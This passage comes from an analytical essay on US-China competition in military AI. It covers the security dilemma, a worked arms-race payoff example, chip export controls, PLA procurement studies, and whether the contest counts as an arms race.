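Organizations are slow to change too. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that militaries adopt an innovation faster when it costs less and requires less reorganization. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require extensive reorganization, so few navies have mastered them. A downloaded AI model is cheap, but using it well requires changing how an army collects data, trains officers and delegates decisions. The PLA's record is mixed. It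 created an Information Support Force in April 2024 to run its networks, and units in several provinces use AI to manage warehouses. But the experts in Bresnick's study complained that the PLA lacked common standards for data and for intelligent weapons.

How long an army has to catch up depends on when the war starts. Takagi notes that in 1940 France had more and better tanks than Germany but used them to support infantry. Germany had been working on its theory of armoured warfare since the 1920s, and France could not reorganize its army during an invasion. An army can make up a lag of a few months in peacetime, but not during a war that lasts only weeks.

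There is a strong argument that even a lag of months could matter. AI already does part of the work of AI research, so a leader may be able to use its lead to move faster. If a laboratory is six months ahead and AI then doubles the speed of its research, its six-month lead comes to represent a year of progress at the old rate. The follower is then further behind in capability, even though the lag in months is the same. Some *PLA Daily* contributors expect something similar in war, with AI that upgrades itself at high speed. But the follower can speed up its research in the same way, and the leader still has to get a better model to its troops.

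Cyberattacks avoid much of that delay. If a model finds a flaw in an enemy's command network, an army can exploit it the same day without buying an aircraft or retraining a brigade. AI could find many such flaws before a defender with a weaker model could find and repair them. The PLA's command system would be an obvious target, and Jones and colleagues recommend attacking its networks aggressively in wartime to set commanders and commissars against each other. But the attacker needs a way in, and each flaw is useful only until the defender repairs it. The resulting confusion also matters little unless other forces are ready to exploit it.

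### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest for missile defence, electronic warfare and cyberattack. In these kinds of fighting, people often react too slowly, software is taking over tasks that once required human skill, and a lead of a few months could matter. This is true whether or not AI amounts to a new form of war.

The claim that a lag in military AI means decisive defeat is much weaker for long wars, in which each side has time to copy the other and build more weapons. It is also weak for undersea warfare, where data is scarce and communication is difficult, and it fails for nuclear war as long as enough weapons and the means of ordering their use survive. A war over Taiwan might open with missile salvos and cyberattacks, when being behind in AI could be disastrous, and then turn into a blockade lasting months, when ships, missile stocks and trained crews would matter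 more.

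## How fear of a gap could drive an arms race

A lag in military AI would be decisive only in some kinds of fighting, but governments arm according to what they believe. Before 1914 most European leaders expected a short war with limited losses, in which whoever moved first would gain an irreversible advantage. They were wrong about a war fought with trenches and machine guns, but their belief led them to keep military budgets high and react sharply when a rival raised its own. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses this history to help explain how states that would rather keep the peace can end up arming against each other.

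### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Some defences, such as bars on a house's windows, do not threaten the neighbours. But a British navy strong enough to protect the country's imports could also cut off Germany's trade, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis compares states to hunters who have surrounded a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay has good reason to go after the rabbit first.

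A 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan used much the same reasoning. If Britain and Russia both built lines, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memo therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

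The pressure to arm depends mostly on what happens to a state that holds back while its rival does not. If the state would survive, it can wait and see. American opponents of a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. The programme's supporters replied that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Anyone who believes in a decisive generation gap is making the same argument about AI that the supporters made about the hydrogen bomb.

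### An invented example

In this invented example, two states contest a prize worth 100 points, and each must choose whether to race for better military AI. Racing reduces a state's payoff by 10 points. If both race or neither does, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 55 per cent if a lead in AI matters little, or to 90 per cent if it matters a lot.

| What a state does | Its result if a lead gives 55% | Its result if a lead gives 90% |
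|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 50 | 50 |
| Races alone | 45 | 80 |
| Holds back while its rival races | 45 | 10 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 40 | 40 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, if a lead adds more than 10 percentage points, because racing takes away 10. Both states then race and get 40 each, although both would have preferred the 50 they would have had if neither raced. If a lead adds less than 10 points, each state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. For example, if a lead adds 5 points, a lone racer gets 55 minus 10, or 45, which is less than the 50 it would have had without racing.

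Whether a state races depends on how much it expects a lead to give it. Suppose a lead really gives 55 per cent but both states believe it gives 90. Both race and neither gets ahead, so neither finds out that it was wrong. If only one state believes in the large advantage, it races while the other holds back, because holding back gives the other state 45 and racing would give it 40. Chinese fear alone would therefore produce a Chinese build-up, but an arms race would also require Washington to hold a similar belief.

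Even states that believe a lead would be large can also hold back if each can see its rival start racing and match it before the lead matters. A state that races then gets 40 instead of 80, which is less than the 50 it gets from mutual restraint. This works better for warships, which take years to build in visible shipyards, than for software. Jervis recommends inspection for this reason, but inspecting an AI model is much harder than counting missiles, and a military can change the model the day after an inspection.

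### From the Third Offset to the chip controls

Many people in Washington believe in a large lead. Defence secretary Chuck Hagel launched the Third Offset in November 2014. His deputy, Robert Work, wanted learning machines, software to help people decide, teams of people and robots, and autonomous weapons, all joined in one network. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American analyst Paul Scharre quotes Work asking how the United States would respond if its rivals built "Terminators" that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. More recently, defence secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins", according to Lawfare. He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people want.

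PLA researchers studied the Third Offset closely, and Kania found that the PLA was working towards several of the same capabilities. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who ran war-gaming research at the PLA's National Defense University, examined Deep Green, a Pentagon research programme on software to help commanders plan. This is good evidence that American military AI influenced Chinese work.

Yet some of that work is older than the Third Offset. A Chinese government programme funded intelligent robots and computing in the mid-1980s. The state missile maker CASIC took up "missile intelligentization" in the early 2000s, and a team at the National University of Defense Technology began work on smarter command software in 2006. American plans probably sped up and redirected efforts that China would have made anyway.

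Kania's advice to Washington illustrates the dilemma. She warned that competition in AI could produce "destabilizing arms race dynamics", and proposed talks between American and Chinese experts, a Pentagon working group on escalation and thorough testing of military AI. But she also wanted the United States to spend more on research, attract more of the world's best scientists and screen Chinese investment. She suggested restricting transfers of critical hardware, such as machine-learning chips. These measures might well make the United States safer, but they would tend to widen the gap that she said the PLA feared. She didn't expect controls to be enough, because China was getting better at innovating on its own.

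In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing the Chinese military's use of AI as one reason. A Chinese officer who already fears a generation gap could easily see these controls as an attempt to create one.

China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization that December. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. It also put more effort into producing its own chips, which an essay reposted by Longterm Wiki treats as a sign that the controls backfired. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, argues that they significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking, according to Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. Both could be right, since controls can slow an industry while making a government more determined to build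 it up. But China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls, since its national AI plan called for domestic AI hardware in 2017.

American policy has not moved steadily towards tighter limits either. President Trump later approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, in return for a 25 per cent fee. A government convinced that a lead in AI would decide a war would hardly sell its rival the means of catching up, so commercial interests must also matter.

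Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, two civilian academics in Shanghai, argue in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The Trend towards AI in American Military Strategy and Its Effects", 2024) that America's turn to military AI will push other states to follow. In their account, great powers cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they assume the worst, copy each other and spend more. The more they invest, the less safe they may become. Liu and Li think "winner takes all" stakes make the competition especially intense, because whoever masters the new technology may be able to strike in ways its rivals cannot answer.

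A page later they undercut this by arguing that AI also helps weaker armies, citing Ukraine's resistance to Russia. If that is right, coming second is much less dangerous than "winner takes all" implies. They end by advising China to talk to the United States and avoid being dragged into an arms race, but also to speed up its AI industry and modernize its national security system. An American reader would probably pay more attention to the second half of that advice. Their article is a forecast about states in general, and it isn't evidence of why the PLA bought any particular system.

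### What the PLA is buying

The best public evidence on purchases is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. By comparison, China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA published 1,039 of the notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent. Their total value rose by 12.5 per cent.

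These figures leave out secret contracts, which probably include some of the most important ones. They are also based on a broad definition of AI that includes logistics systems and virtual reality. The growth is real but too modest to look like panic, and two years are too few to establish a trend.

The PLA's public requests to suppliers are more informative about its motives. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. They looked mainly at command, intelligence and targeting, and found an emphasis on countering American advantages. Many requests were for technology to detect American ships and submarines or to counteract American space systems. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments more than a mass build-up.

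Other requests had little to do with American technology. The PLA wanted facial recognition to guard its bases, tools for recovering deleted data, and decision software to make up for its officers' weaknesses. It also wanted American-designed chips. Probasco and colleagues conclude that relaxing export controls would help the PLA, so evidence of Chinese buying becomes an argument for tighter American limits. Bresnick, however, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks reproduced by CSET, that the range of technologies involved points to America's "limited ability" to constrain China's military modernization.

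### Other reasons to build military AI

China might be buying much of this even if nobody in the PLA feared a generation gap. The most obvious reason is Taiwan. A government that wants the option of blockading or invading the island needs to find American ships before they can intervene, whether or not its own forces are behind. The requests for maritime sensors fit this explanation at least as well as they fit fear of a gap.

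Taiwan also limits how far the security dilemma applies. Jervis's model works best for states that are content with what they have and arm only because they distrust each other. He warns that leaders who see every rival as merely frightened may appease an aggressor, as Britain did with Hitler. China wants to change Taiwan's status, so reassurance alone would not remove its reasons to arm. But it may also believe that American forces near Taiwan threaten China itself, in which case both ambition and fear would lead it to buy the same weapons.

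Industrial policy explains more of China's civilian AI effort than of the PLA's. The 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, by 2030. Companies also wanted government support. Baidu's chief executive, Li Yanhong, had been calling for a "China Brain" project since 2015, and Kania thinks later government plans may partly reflect such lobbying. In CSET's procurement study, nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership. These firms now have their own reasons to want the PLA to keep buying.

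The possibility that officers warn of a gap to win funding is harder to test, because an officer who sincerely fears a gap and one who wants a bigger laboratory can write the same article. Many officers probably have both motives. Even if officers are seeking funding, the fear could still matter, because it would persuade the people who control the money.

Even without fear of a gap, the Party's own goals and a deadline from Xi give the military bureaucracy enough reason to buy drones and AI. On 30 July 2026, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, that the armed forces should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an intelligent military system. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he tied this to the PLA's goals for its centenary in 2027 and to the longer programme of military modernization. The report also covers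 corruption, training and loyalty to the Party, but does not mention the United States or a gap. However, an official summary may leave out the frankest remarks.

These goals are partly tied to the fear, since the PLA judges what is "world-class" by comparison with America's forces. Without American progress in AI, China would probably still be modernizing, but it might have chosen different technologies or moved more slowly. The requests aimed at particular American advantages are the clearest sign that China is responding directly to the United States.

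### Whether "arms race" is the right label

Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their competition and not because of domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and arms-race growth at over 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25. The classic cases are the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear race of the Cold War.

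Military AI fell far short of this when Scharre wrote. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described the contest as an "adoption competition", won by whichever side makes best use of technology that both have. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, fast but below Wallace's threshold. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that profit drives most AI development and that the leading companies are not building weapons.

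The main weakness in this argument is that spending is a poor measure of what software can do. A battleship's cost gives some idea of its power, but a military can download a capable AI model for free. The companies' motives also matter less once an army can use their products. If an arms race means that each side's effort is largely a response to the other's, each side's motives matter more than its spending. The Third Offset and the PLA's requests show some mutual response, but Taiwan, industrial policy and the Party's deadlines make it hard to say that this response accounts for most of China's effort.

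Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" to "arms race", but he still sees risks in the competition. Each side may automate more of its forces to keep up with the other, until combat moves too fast for people to control. He compares this to stock markets, where high-speed trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading, but no one has a similar power to halt a war. He accepts the term "arms race" in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey, which both evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other.

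He also fears that people who believe they are in a race will skip safety tests. The developers of the V-22, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which then caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. They were hurrying to meet a funding deadline, and fear of a foreign rival would add to such pressure. Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment suggests he is right to worry.

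### Room for restraint

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Handing that decision to a machine would gain either country very little and could destroy both, so neither gave up much by agreeing. The agreement leaves out conventional forces and cyberattacks, where a lead in AI could matter most. It is a political statement with no inspections, and Biden left office two months later, so its force now depends on whether Xi and Trump choose to honour it.

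Restraint might spread further if both governments came to believe that racing could itself cause a disaster, for example by producing AI that nobody can control. Suppose that in the example with the large lead, racing by one state or both also lowers each state's payoff by 40. A lone racer now gets 40 instead of 80, which is less than the 50 from mutual restraint, so each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because it would get 0 instead of minus 30. Like Jervis's hunters, both states would want the same outcome but could still miss it, because neither could check that the other was holding back.
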